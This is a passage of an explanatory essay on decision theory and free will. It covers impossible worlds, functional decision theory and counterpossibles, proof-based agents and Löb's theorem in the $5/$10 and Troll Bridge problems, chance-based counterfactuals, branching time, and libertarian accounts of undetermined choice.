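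Other philosophers would change the theory of counterfactuals. Daniel Nolan has proposed that we hold both the past and the laws fixed, even when this leads to a contradiction. "If Ana had lowered her hand, the motion would have failed" is then about a world with exactly our past and laws in which her hand is down. No such world is possible, so Nolan uses "impossible worlds", descriptions of ways things could not be. Schwarz has explored a similar idea.

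Impossible worlds avoid the proof because the two zeros in the table no longer have to be zeros. Suppose Vera is 99 per cent confident of L, 50 per cent confident of H, and regards the two as independent. Whichever option she supposes, her probabilities can stay as they are:

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
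| Suppose she keeps it down | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

Endorsing the laws is then worth 0.99 and denying them is worth 0.01. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth 0.5M and keeping it down is worth 0.5M + T. She gets both answers that causal decision theorists wanted, but only by giving nearly half the weight in each row to a contradictory situation.

Elga thinks this gives up a fairly basic assumption of the theory, and that the appeal of doing so depends on whether someone can provide a new foundation. An ordinary possible world is consistent, so it settles what else is true in it. In an impossible world where Ana's hand is down, the past and the laws still entail that it stays up. We therefore need some rule to stop us from also inferring, from her hand being up, that the motion passed.

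Holding everything fixed doesn't help with bets on the past either. Simone would still be 99 per cent confident in the claim about the past when supposing that she accepts the bet, so accepting would again be worth $9,899.90. Causal decision theorists need a separate fix for her bet, such as Selective CDT. But Kment shows that an agent who combined impossible worlds with Selective CDT would still raise her hand in the bet with the coin, because either option in that case could win or lose without breaking the laws of nature.

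## The case for supposing a different output of one's own algorithm

The theories discussed so far evaluate an agent's act, such as Ana's hand going down. Some theorists prefer to evaluate the output of the computation that produces the act. They usually use computer programs to explain why, because two programs can be exactly alike.

### One machine or one computation

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, knows that the other is identical, and cares only about its own payoff. These are the payoffs for the program on the left:

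| | Right program cooperates | Right program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Left program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Left program defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose we intervene on the left program's action. Neither action causally influences the other, so the right program's action stays as it was. If p is the probability that the right program cooperates:

U(cooperate) = 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

U(defect) = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

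Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. Under CDT both programs defect, and each receives 1.

Suppose instead that the shared computation returns a different answer. If it returns "cooperate", both programs cooperate and each receives 2. If it returns "defect", both defect and each receives 1. The left program should therefore cooperate. The payoffs of 3 and 0 cannot occur, because they require one computation to return two answers to the same question.

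The left program could defect while the right one cooperated if the left machine's hardware failed. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, a small miracle might make a transistor misfire. On Dorr's, a microscopic difference in the past might send a stray particle through the machine's memory. Either way, the machine fails to carry out its program's decision, so the counterfactual seems irrelevant to what the program should decide.

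Soares and Fallenstein also find it unclear where to intervene. A causal model needs a single variable for the agent's action, but an accurate description of a computer covers a huge number of transistors. If the agent runs on several machines at once, it is hard to say which parts of those machines make up its action.

Joe Carlsmith considers a similar dilemma in *Can you control the past?*, where an AI system and its copy are light-years apart in identical simulated rooms. If the system wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. Carlsmith connects this with compatibilism, accepting both that the past and the laws allow only one choice and that the agent is free to make either. He infers that the agent is in some sense free to choose the past, a conclusion Van Inwagen treats as absurd in his argument. Carlsmith means only that the agent's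 choice on Friday settles what Monday's state was always going to produce, not that the past changes.

The programs don't have to match perfectly. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better whenever the two agree more than 75 per cent of the time.

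An agent who follows EDT also cooperates in these cases, because its cooperation is evidence that the other program will cooperate. So the dilemma is a problem for CDT, but it doesn't show that anyone needs algorithmic counterfactuals.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. It descends from work that Wei Dai and Yudkowsky did independently around 2009. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, states the theory as a formula, which in the notation used for EDT and CDT becomes:

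F(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ ‖ my algorithm returns A) · u(A & Kᵢ)

Here P(K ‖ X) is the agent's probability for K when it supposes counterfactually that X is true. Replacing "my algorithm returns A" with "I do A" gives a formula for CDT.

To apply the formula, an agent has to know what else would change if its algorithm's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Humans and aliens could build calculators on opposite sides of the universe that gave the same answer to a sum, even if no common cause explained the agreement. But if both calculators happened to be pink, imagining one in a different color would give us no reason to imagine the other in a different color too.

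In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so her prediction depends on that function's output. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values as in EDT. Susan's lesion doesn't model her decision, so her risk of cancer, c, stays the same whatever her algorithm returns. Smoking is worth 10 − 1,000c and abstaining −1,000c, so she should smoke, as CDT also recommends. FDT gives this result without the tickle defence.

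Another example, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit, separates FDT from both rivals. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but is 99 per cent accurate at telling whether the agent will keep it. Death is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both EDT and CDT she should refuse. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. FDT compares the two outputs like this:

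F(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

F(refuse) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

She should therefore pay, even though she is already safe. For the same reason, an agent who follows FDT takes only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and leaves behind the $1,000 visible in the other.

Like other defenders of one-boxing, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a rule by how well its followers do. They say it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rational choice from people we love for fear that following it would leave them worse off. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this way of judging choices in *On Functional Decision Theory* and considers it rational to take both boxes in the transparent case too. Schwarz asks which act is best for someone already looking at the money, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares ask which way of deciding is best to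 have.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Suppose the program in the prisoner's dilemma returns "cooperate". Its code and input fix its output, so the counterfactual "if the program had returned 'defect'" starts from something that is false in every possible world. Philosophers call such a counterfactual a "counterpossible".

Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles* that standard theories make every counterfactual with an impossible supposition vacuously true. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual can be false only if its supposition is true in some possible world, and there is no possible world where the program returns "defect". "If the program had returned 'defect', it would have received 1" is therefore true, but so is "it would have received a million", so an agent can't use such counterfactuals to rank its options.

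Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which one it is, so this example shows only that people can reason about open questions. Soares and Fallenstein give a more useful example, which is that much of the encryption on the internet would fail if P were equal to NP, roughly meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This would still seem informative even if somebody proved that P and NP are different.

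An agent might try to avoid counterpossibles by asking what would happen if it used a different function, much as Chris Leong suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares find that this doesn't help. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. If the agent imagines having another function while the predictor still models the old one, the prediction no longer matches the choice. To restore the match, the agent must imagine the predictor treating the old function as if it returned something else, which is the kind of counterpossible the agent was trying to avoid.

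Kocurek offers a way around this. "The winner might have been Danish" can mean that a different person might have won. Similarly, "my algorithm might have returned 'defect'" can mean that I might have had a different algorithm, which is possible. The predictor would then have modelled that algorithm, so her prediction would still match. This reading makes the supposition consistent, but it requires a different past, because the agent must have had the other algorithm before the predictor examined it.

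Kocurek thinks this reading is enough for most people, because they don't know which algorithm they use. Ana, for example, has never seen a specification of how she decides. The difficulty returns for an agent who is certain which function it computes and would remain certain while supposing a different output. A person might reach this position after brain scans, but Kocurek considers it more likely for an artificial agent that can read its own code.

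### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein tried to make such suppositions precise in two ways. One is a "logical graph", a causal model with an extra variable for the algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from this variable to both programs' actions, so setting it to "defect" makes both defect.

Supposing a different output of one's own algorithm works only after somebody has drawn the right graph. If the opponent's code is in another programming language or deliberately scrambled, it may be very hard to tell that it computes the same function as the agent's. It is also unclear how far the change should spread. An opponent that copies the agent's output changes with it, but another opponent might rely on a rough model of the agent that doesn't include the agent's code.

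Their other attempt needs no graph. The environment is itself a program that contains the agent and returns an outcome, so the agent can look for proofs about what that program returns. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. The agent works down its list of outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for an action with a proof that "if I return this action, the environment returns this outcome", and it takes the first action it finds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the search goes as follows:

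1. The agent looks for a way to receive 3. It finds no proof that cooperating leads to 3, because if it cooperates, so does its opponent. It finds no proof for defecting either, because then both defect.
2. It looks for a way to receive 2. From the two programs' code, it can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too and the payoff is 2.
3. It cooperates and stops searching.

Through the proof, the agent has identified the copy without anyone pointing it out. The agent also doesn't need to consider impossible worlds, because the statements it proves are "material conditionals". A material conditional "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false.

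The procedure defines a good choice but isn't a practical program, because it requires a way of telling whether a proof exists, and no ordinary program can always do that. It also has trouble when outcomes depend on chance, because there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome. The obvious fix is to calculate expected values conditional on each output, but the output that the algorithm doesn't return may have probability zero.

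### The choice between $5 and $10

Material conditionals cause trouble if an agent rejects options because it has proved that they would be worse. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and knows its own code. It first looks for a proof of this statement:

S: If the program takes the $10, it receives less than $5.

The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise takes the $10. If its search is thorough enough, it takes the $5, even though the rule seems sensible and S seems obviously false.

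The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. It states that a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because someone who trusts the system would expect it to prove such a statement about every P, including false ones.

A comment under Jessica Taylor's post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* gives a general argument that applies to the $5 and $10 like this:

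1. Suppose the system proves S.
2. The program finds the proof and takes the $5, because that is what its code makes it do.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so S is true, since a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false.
4. So if the system proves S, S is true. These steps use only facts about the program's code, so the system can prove this as well.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
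6. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument uses no information about what happens to someone who takes the $10. S is true only because the program rejects the $10, which it does only because it has proved S. Everything the program has proved is correct, but none of it shows what the program would have gained by choosing differently.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids this trap because it looks for proofs of good outcomes, starting with getting $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Assuming that arithmetic proves no falsehoods, there is no such proof. The agent does find a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed more generally that an agent of this kind gets the best outcome it can prove attainable.

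The procedure loses this protection when it evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "low", although "high" would yield 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return "medium", and therefore also that if it returns "medium", the outcome is 3. A search that checks "medium" before "high" therefore selects "medium" as the best action. This suggests that the procedure works for an agent's own choice because of a special feature of that case, not because material conditionals describe what would have happened.

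Another remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves which option it will take immediately takes the other one. If the program proved S, it could combine S with the fact that taking the $10 yields $10 to prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10 instead of the $5. But agents with this rule fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as having proved that it wouldn't cross. By another argument from Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it doesn't cross, although the troll would have let it cross for an ordinary reason.

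### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor begins with a robot that learns its source code is A and then chooses X over Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. If it still wants to say it could have chosen Y, it seems to need a logically incoherent world in which A returns Y. Taylor thinks nobody could give a complete account of such worlds, because anyone who reasons about them for long enough reaches a contradiction.

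One of Taylor's alternatives is "counterfactual nonrealism", which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can compare material conditionals about X and Y. Once it has chosen X, every conditional about Y is vacuously true. This resembles Kapitan's view that an option only has to be open relative to the agent's beliefs, but Taylor is concerned about agents with different amounts of information. An observer with more computing power may already know that the robot will choose X, and then has no useful way to judge whether X was better than Y. The robot can also fall into the $5 and $10 trap. Abram Demski suggests replacing material conditionals with conditional probabilities that don't come from dividing one probability by another, and claims this could avoid both the trap and Troll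 Bridge.

Taylor prefers her other alternative, "policy-dependent source code". A policy assigns an action to every possible series of observations. One piece of code can't produce two different policies. If the robot had chosen Y, its policy, and therefore its code, would have been different, and it would have seen some other code, B, when it looked. This situation contains no contradiction.

For the programmers to have written B instead of A, something must have led them to it. Taylor accepts that the differences go back in time to different initial conditions, laws or random events, or to a different location for the agent. Her account therefore implies, like Dorr's, that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, both programs would defect if the programmers would have installed the new code on both machines.

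This also prevents the $5 and $10 argument from settling the choice. A proof that code A takes the $5 doesn't rule out taking the $10, because a program that took the $10 would have had different code.

Demski replies that the most plausible world with different code may be very different from ours. In one example, a program repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must consider a world where its code goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such code is likely only in a world where going right usually pays $100, in which case the program would go right and receive $5. He fears that it could keep making this mistake, because there might always be some world where it goes right on the next turn and going right pays well.

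Taylor answered that algorithmic counterfactuals are even stranger. If the program turns right, it might have a different goal, or it might not be maximising anything. Either is easier to imagine than code that maximises dollars yet returns the smaller amount. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his problem.

Another commenter would keep the change small by imagining code exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her view. The change resembles Lewis's small miracle, except that it is already in the code when a predictor examines the code, so the prediction changes too. But in a problem like Troll Bridge, an agent could be punished for having such an exception. Taylor says her theory is not yet well worked out, and one thing it lacks is a rule for choosing the alternative code.

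### Recent work

Kocurek argues that a theory of counterpossibles can be given even for agents who are certain of their own algorithms, but that it is still unclear which theory is best. Some philosophers, such as Nolan, add impossible worlds to Lewis's rankings. Others extend causal models with variables for mathematical facts, which would give Soares and Fallenstein's logical graph a more general foundation. Kocurek favours treating a counterpossible as a supposition about language. To suppose that the algorithm returns "defect", the agent considers an interpretation of the sentence's terms that makes it true, and checks what else is true on that interpretation.

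Kocurek is partly replying to Schwarz, who worried that supposing an impossibility would break the rules of probability. If an agent supposes both A and not-A, each seems to get probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the "not" that the agent uses in its own reasoning from the "not" that a theorist uses to describe that reasoning. The agent can accept "A and not-A" in its own language while the theorist's description obeys the ordinary rules. But he acknowledges that the agent still needs to know which reinterpretations are reasonable. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs a reason to prefer a reinterpretation on which both programs defect to one on which only its own program defects.

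General work on the logic of these statements continues, for instance in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). There is also still no agreement on the cases that motivated FDT. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticizes decision theorists for often claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. His criticism extends to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the journal article that presents FDT. He proposes measuring a theory by what would happen if an intervention, such as an education programme, made a whole population follow it. This would make it easier to test the argument that FDT's followers do better, though Schwarz would still deny that the argument settles which choices are rational.

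### Whether there is a problem at all

Some people in the forum debate think this literature addresses a problem that doesn't exist. One of them argues that logical counterfactuals fail only if the world is deterministic, the agent knows practically everything about it, and the agent can't set any of that knowledge aside. Nobody knows whether determinism is true, no agent knows nearly that much, and people set knowledge aside whenever they consider a hypothesis. On this view, a hypothesis leads to contradictions only if someone adds it to a complete description of reality instead of keeping it separate.

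An opponent replies that the hypothesis "code A returns Y" contradicts itself when A actually returns something else, regardless of other assumptions. A's output follows from its code by computation alone, so one can derive the contradiction without observing the world. But the opponent concedes that without determinism or known source code, there is no obvious reason to consider impossible worlds.

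Another participant doesn't make this concession. People can build computers out of chancy parts, so the problem should remain even if physics is indeterministic. To see why, suppose that each machine in the prisoner's dilemma has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what its program returns, and that the program in fact returns "cooperate":

| What we suppose | Left machine | Chance that the right machine cooperates | Left program's expected payoff |
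|---|---|---|---|
| The program returns "cooperate" and the left machine obeys | Cooperates | 99.9% | 1.998 |
| The program returns "cooperate" and the left machine malfunctions | Defects | 99.9% | 2.998 |
| The program returns "defect" and the left machine obeys | Defects | 0.1% | 1.002 |

The past and the laws allow both situations where the program returns "cooperate". If the agent compares only these, defecting looks better by 1. To find that it should cooperate, it must consider the last row, where the program returns something it doesn't actually return. The chancy hardware gives the left machine two possible futures, but supporters of FDT think comparing them leads to the wrong choice.

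A program could also use chance deliberately by calculating a probability of cooperating and then consulting a random device. Both actions would be physically possible, but a fixed calculation would still determine the probability. To find out whether another probability would be better, the program would have to suppose that the calculation had a different result.

The critic's first two conditions are therefore stronger than necessary. A contradiction arises if a computation has only one possible result and the agent knows its own code and input well enough to derive that result. A short program in an indeterministic world could know this much about itself and very little else. The $5 and $10 problem can even arise before the program has run its own code to see what it will do. But the critic is right about Ana. She doesn't know her own algorithm, so she can suppose that she lowers her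 hand without contradicting anything she knows.

Erasing what an agent knows about its decision, as Leong's method does, can remove the contradiction but doesn't determine what else to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can imagine that only its own program defects, which gives it 3, or that both programs defect, which gives it 1. A commenter under Taylor's post regards such choices as a matter of design, but this one settles whether the agent should cooperate.

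The opposing side must assume that the right program's output should vary with the left one's when the left program considers its options. Causal decision theorists reject this. They can defect after imagining a hardware fault, without supposing a mathematical falsehood. Evidential decision theorists agree that the outputs should vary together, but they can use conditional probabilities as long as the agent thinks it might return either answer. Algorithmic counterfactuals are therefore most important to someone who rejects both causal and evidential decision theory, or who wants to advise an agent that already knows what its code will return.

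## What an undetermined choice would and would not add

If Ana's choice is open, she can suppose that she lowers her hand without changing the past or breaking a law of nature. But to compare her options, she also needs to know what would follow from each, and an open future may leave that unsettled too. It is unclear whether an undetermined choice would be under her control or just luck.

### A bet that nobody took

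Suppose a friend offers Ana a bet. If she accepts, he will toss a fair coin, and she will win $30 if it lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails. If she refuses, he won't toss it. Suppose also that the past and the laws of nature don't settle how a coin toss will land. If Ana refuses, would she have won if she had accepted?

Lewis and Stalnaker both evaluate counterfactuals by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, but they give different answers. Lewis allows several worlds to tie as most similar. Among the tied worlds where Ana accepts, the coin lands heads in some and tails in others, so "she would have won" and "she would have lost" are both false. Stalnaker thinks a counterfactual is about a single selected world. The coin lands one way or the other in that world, so it is true that either she would have won or she would have lost, which is an instance of the principle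 called "conditional excluded middle". But nothing about our world determines which of the tied worlds to select, so neither half is definitely true.

The disagreement affects the version of causal decision theory (CDT) in which an agent weights each outcome by her confidence that the option would lead to it. If Ana agrees with Lewis and knows that the toss is chancy, she should give both counterfactuals a probability of zero:

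U(accept) = 0 × 30 + 0 × (−10) = 0

Refusing is also worth 0, so she should be indifferent. She should also be indifferent to a bet that pays $1,000,000 on heads and costs $1 on tails, which is absurd. If she agrees with Stalnaker, she can divide her confidence equally between the two counterfactuals, and accepting is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = $10. That answer is sensible, but it is hard to say what she is 50 per cent confident of, since no fact makes one counterfactual true rather than the other.

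Suppose the friend tosses the coin anyway after Ana refuses, and it lands heads. Most people would tell her she would have won. Her refusal didn't affect the toss, so they hold the result fixed when they imagine her accepting. But if she had accepted, the toss would still have been in the future, and the coin could have landed either way.

### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

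Many people would say that a heavily biased coin would land heads, even if they wouldn't say this about a fair one. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that they are wrong. Suppose a coin has a one in a million chance of landing tails, and consider what would happen if someone tossed it 100 million times:

1. Assume that whatever would be extremely likely to happen would happen.
2. Each toss would have a 99.9999 per cent chance of landing heads, so each toss would land heads.
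3. So all 100 million tosses would land heads.
4. But the chance of getting heads every time would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it would be extremely likely that at least one toss landed tails.
5. So at least one toss would land tails, which contradicts step 3.

A stricter standard for "extremely likely" doesn't help, because a longer series of tosses produces the same contradiction. Hájek therefore rejects the first step and concludes that "the coin would land heads" is false if a toss would have any chance of landing tails.

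He also argues from the claim that if someone tossed the coin, it might land tails. It seems contradictory to add that it would land heads, so if the first claim is true, the second must be false.

Quantum mechanics appears to give ordinary events a tiny chance of going wrong. Hájek says that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false because there is always a minute chance that he won't come down, though he thinks it is usually still acceptable to say such things. Ana's original thought, "If I lowered it, the motion would fail", is false for the same reason if there is any objective chance of a miscount. An open future therefore threatens the counterfactual she was relying on. That counterfactual might be false even if determinism is true, because Hájek has another argument based on imprecision. Ana could lower her hand in many slightly different ways, and the teller might miscount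 after some of them.

One response is to revise Lewis's account so that worlds where freakish things happen count as less similar to ours. Williams (2007) thinks there is a strong case against Lewis's original account if the laws are chancy, and develops a new version. Hájek replies to such proposals that if the coin lands heads in all the most similar worlds, it is no longer true that it might land tails. In any case, neither result of a fair toss is freakish, so the revision wouldn't tell Ana whether she would have won.

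Stefánsson (2017) proposes in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* that some facts about what would have happened are basic, meaning that nothing else explains them. One such fact could make it true that Ana would have won. Hájek rejects these "counterfacts" in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if they exist, nobody can observe them, so Ana's best guide to whether she would win is still the chance of heads.

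Kocurek defends a different response in a discussion of *Kocurek on chance and would*. He thinks that "it could land tails" and "it would land heads" can both be true, although they can't both have a chance of 1. People hear a contradiction because they consider whether both claims could be settled. If counterfactuals can have chances in this way, Ana's 50 per cent confidence can match the chance that she would have won.

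### Using chances instead

Ana can avoid the whole dispute by asking only what the chances would be. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that the earliest causal theories assumed there was always a fact about which outcome each option would lead to, whereas Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed only that there was a fact about the chance of each outcome. If K₁, K₂ and so on are complete hypotheses about the chances, Skyrms's formula is:

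U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ Chᵢ(Oⱼ | A) · u(Oⱼ)

Here Chᵢ(Oⱼ | A) is the chance of outcome Oⱼ given option A, according to hypothesis Kᵢ. The agent works out an option's expected value under each hypothesis, then weights it by her confidence in that hypothesis.

Suppose Ana is 80 per cent confident that her friend's coin is fair. Otherwise, she thinks, it has only a 10 per cent chance of landing heads:

| Hypothesis | Ana's confidence | Chance of heads if she accepts | Value of accepting |
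|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 80% | 50% | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = $10 |
| The coin is biased | 20% | 10% | 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 10 = −$6 |

Accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = $6.80, so she should take the bet. She doesn't need a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. The same method works for her vote, even if Hájek is right that "the motion would fail" is false.

The formula still ranks two-boxing above one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. By the time the agent chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty, so the chance that it is full is 1 or 0 whichever option she takes. *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams 2014) argues that conditional chances like these should guide agents' suppositions in causal decision theory.

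An open future seems to help with this formula. The usual definition of a conditional chance divides the chance that A and O both happen by the chance that A happens. If the past determines that Ana keeps her hand up, the chance that she lowers it is zero and the division is impossible. Ana's uncertainty about her choice avoids the similar problem in evidential decision theory (EDT), but it doesn't help here because it doesn't affect the objective chance. If her choice is open and each option has a positive chance, the definition works.

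A determinist can reply that we should treat conditional chances as basic, as *Decision-making under determinism* recommends. Suppose the past rules out anyone ever tossing a particular coin. It still makes sense to say that a toss would have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, because of the coin's shape and weight and the way people toss coins.

This is less helpful when the outcome depends on the past and the laws themselves. Vera, the physicist discussed earlier, must endorse or deny Newton's laws. On the hypothesis that the laws are true and the past determines that she endorses them, we could stipulate that if she denied them, the chance that she was wrong would be 1. This gives the correct result that she should endorse them. But we haven't said what the situation would be like if she denied them, and it can't combine the actual past, the truth of the laws and her denial. Skyrms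 analysed chances as the probabilities an agent should have after learning certain facts about the world. If those facts include the laws but leave her choice open, they must also leave open some of the past that determines it. The situations where she denies the laws then have a different past, as on Dorr's account.

### Trees of possible futures

A standard decision table for the bet has one column for "the coin would land heads" and another for "the coin would land tails". If Ana refuses, there may be no fact about which column applies. Philosophers who believe in an open future often use a branching tree instead. Each point in the tree is a moment, and each complete path through it, called a history, is one way that everything could go. Histories can share a past, but once they separate they never rejoin.

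Three histories pass through the moment when Ana chooses:

| History | Ana's choice | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Accepts | The coin lands heads | +$30 |
| h₂ | Accepts | The coin lands tails | −$10 |
| h₃ | Refuses | The coin stays in the pocket | $0 |

Before Ana chooses, "Ana will win" is true on h₁ and false on h₂ and h₃, so it isn't settled. Once she accepts, h₃ is no longer possible, but h₁ and h₂ remain possible until the coin lands.

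Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu used such trees to analyse what an agent brings about. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups. Ana can choose {h₁, h₂} or {h₃}, but she cannot choose between h₁ and h₂. On one of their definitions, an agent sees to it that something is true if it is true on every history in the group she chooses but not on every history that was possible when she chose. By accepting, Ana sees to it that her friend tosses the coin. She doesn't see to it that she wins, even if the coin lands heads.

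The tree therefore shows when each possibility closes and whether Ana or the coin closes it, which a table of acts and states does not show. If determinism is true, only one history passes through each moment, so by this definition nobody ever sees to anything. A determinist can still draw a tree of the options consistent with what Ana knows, but the branches then represent her ignorance.

The tree doesn't settle whether Ana would have won if she had accepted. In *A Theory of Conditionals in the Context of Branching Time*, Thomason and Gupta (1980) combine branching time with Stalnaker's idea of selecting a world. To evaluate a counterfactual, they favour histories that share as much of the actual past as possible. They also consider functions that assign a future to every moment in the tree, including moments that never come about. Ana would have won relative to one such function and lost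 relative to another, and the tree gives no reason to prefer either.

*Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* (Cantwell 2012) uses a similar combination to formulate CDT in terms of the probabilities of "if" statements. *What if, and when?* (Rumberg and Lauer 2023) uses branching time to analyse present-tense "if" statements, the kind Ana might use before choosing. But Ana can't tell from a tree alone which option is better, because it doesn't include the chances of the branches or the values of the outcomes.

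### Replaying the same moment

In van Inwagen's *Metaphysics* (2009), having free will means sometimes being able to take more than one fork in "the road of time". But he has also argued that it is hard to see how an undetermined choice between forks could be up to the agent.

His argument, from 2000, is about Alice, who is deciding whether to lie. Suppose her choice is undetermined and she lies. God then returns the universe to its exact state just before the choice and lets events unfold again, many times over. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, gives some illustrative results. Alice lies 35 times in the first 100 replays, 326 times in the first 1,000 and 3,076 times in the first 10,000. We would conclude that she has about a 30 per cent chance of lying each time. In Buchak's reconstruction, the argument then runs:

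1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle at some figure as the replays continued.
2. If it would, lying had that figure as its objective chance on the original occasion.
3. If an act has an objective chance, it is not free.
4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free.

Most critics reject the third step, but Buchak rejects the first. That step relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only to events that already have a definite chance, and the argument is trying to establish that Alice's choice has one. If it has none, she might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90 and tell the truth in the next 900. If this pattern continued, the proportion of lies would keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

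If Buchak is right that free choices have no objective chance, we can't calculate the conditional chances in Skyrms's formula by dividing by the chance of the choice. A libertarian who agrees with her must therefore treat those conditional chances as basic, just as a determinist must. The libertarian could defend this with a point Buchak takes from Hájek, that quantum mechanics gives the chance of each result if someone makes a measurement but not the chance that anyone will make it.

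Pruss (2022) doubts that a stable proportion would be evidence against Alice's control. If she did the same thing in every replay, or if the proportion never settled, that would be neutral or evidence against her control. A stable proportion must therefore be neutral or evidence for it, because the possible results cannot all be evidence against the same hypothesis.

But a version of the worry remains even if nobody looks at the proportions. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo describes Clara, who is deciding whether to turn a key to accept a bet. Scientists have secretly put a device in her brain that has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, it scrambles her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or not. If it fails, she decides for herself, but her own undetermined deliberation happens to give each choice a 50 per cent chance too. When the device works,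 it seems not to be up to her whether she turns the key. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain why it is up to her when the device fails, since nothing that happens before her decision explains why she makes one choice rather than the other.

Clara's own deliberation differs from the device in a way that matters to decision theory, because it can respond to reasons. If the bet were much more attractive, her deliberation would probably make her more likely to accept, while the device would still give her a 50 per cent chance of accepting. But responding to reasons doesn't require an undetermined choice, and a deliberation that left less to chance could respond to them more reliably.

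The earlier example of a machine that compares $5 and $10 makes the cost of chance clear. Suppose that after comparing the amounts, it has a chance p of taking the larger one and otherwise takes the smaller. Its expected payoff is:

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

The machine's expected payoff is $9.50 if p is 0.9 and $10 if p is 1, so the machine does best if its comparison leaves only one choice possible. Chance can help in games such as rock paper scissors, where an opponent tries to predict the player's move. But the player only needs to be unpredictable to the opponent, which a deterministic program can be.

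### Where the indeterminism would have to be

Libertarians reply that indeterminism doesn't reduce an agent's control if it occurs in the right place. Robert Kane places it in the effort to make a difficult choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains his view using cases of moral conflict. Suppose Alice believes she should tell the truth but is tempted to lie. Her effort to resist has no exact strength, much as a particle may have no exact position and momentum, so whether the effort succeeds is undetermined. Kane adds that such an effort can't be replayed exactly, because there is no exact strength to reproduce.

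Kane also compares Alice to a man who tries to break a glass table by hitting it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, he is responsible if it does, because he did what he was trying to do. To cover the case where Alice lies, Kane says she is making two efforts at once, one to choose honesty and one to choose the lie. Whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

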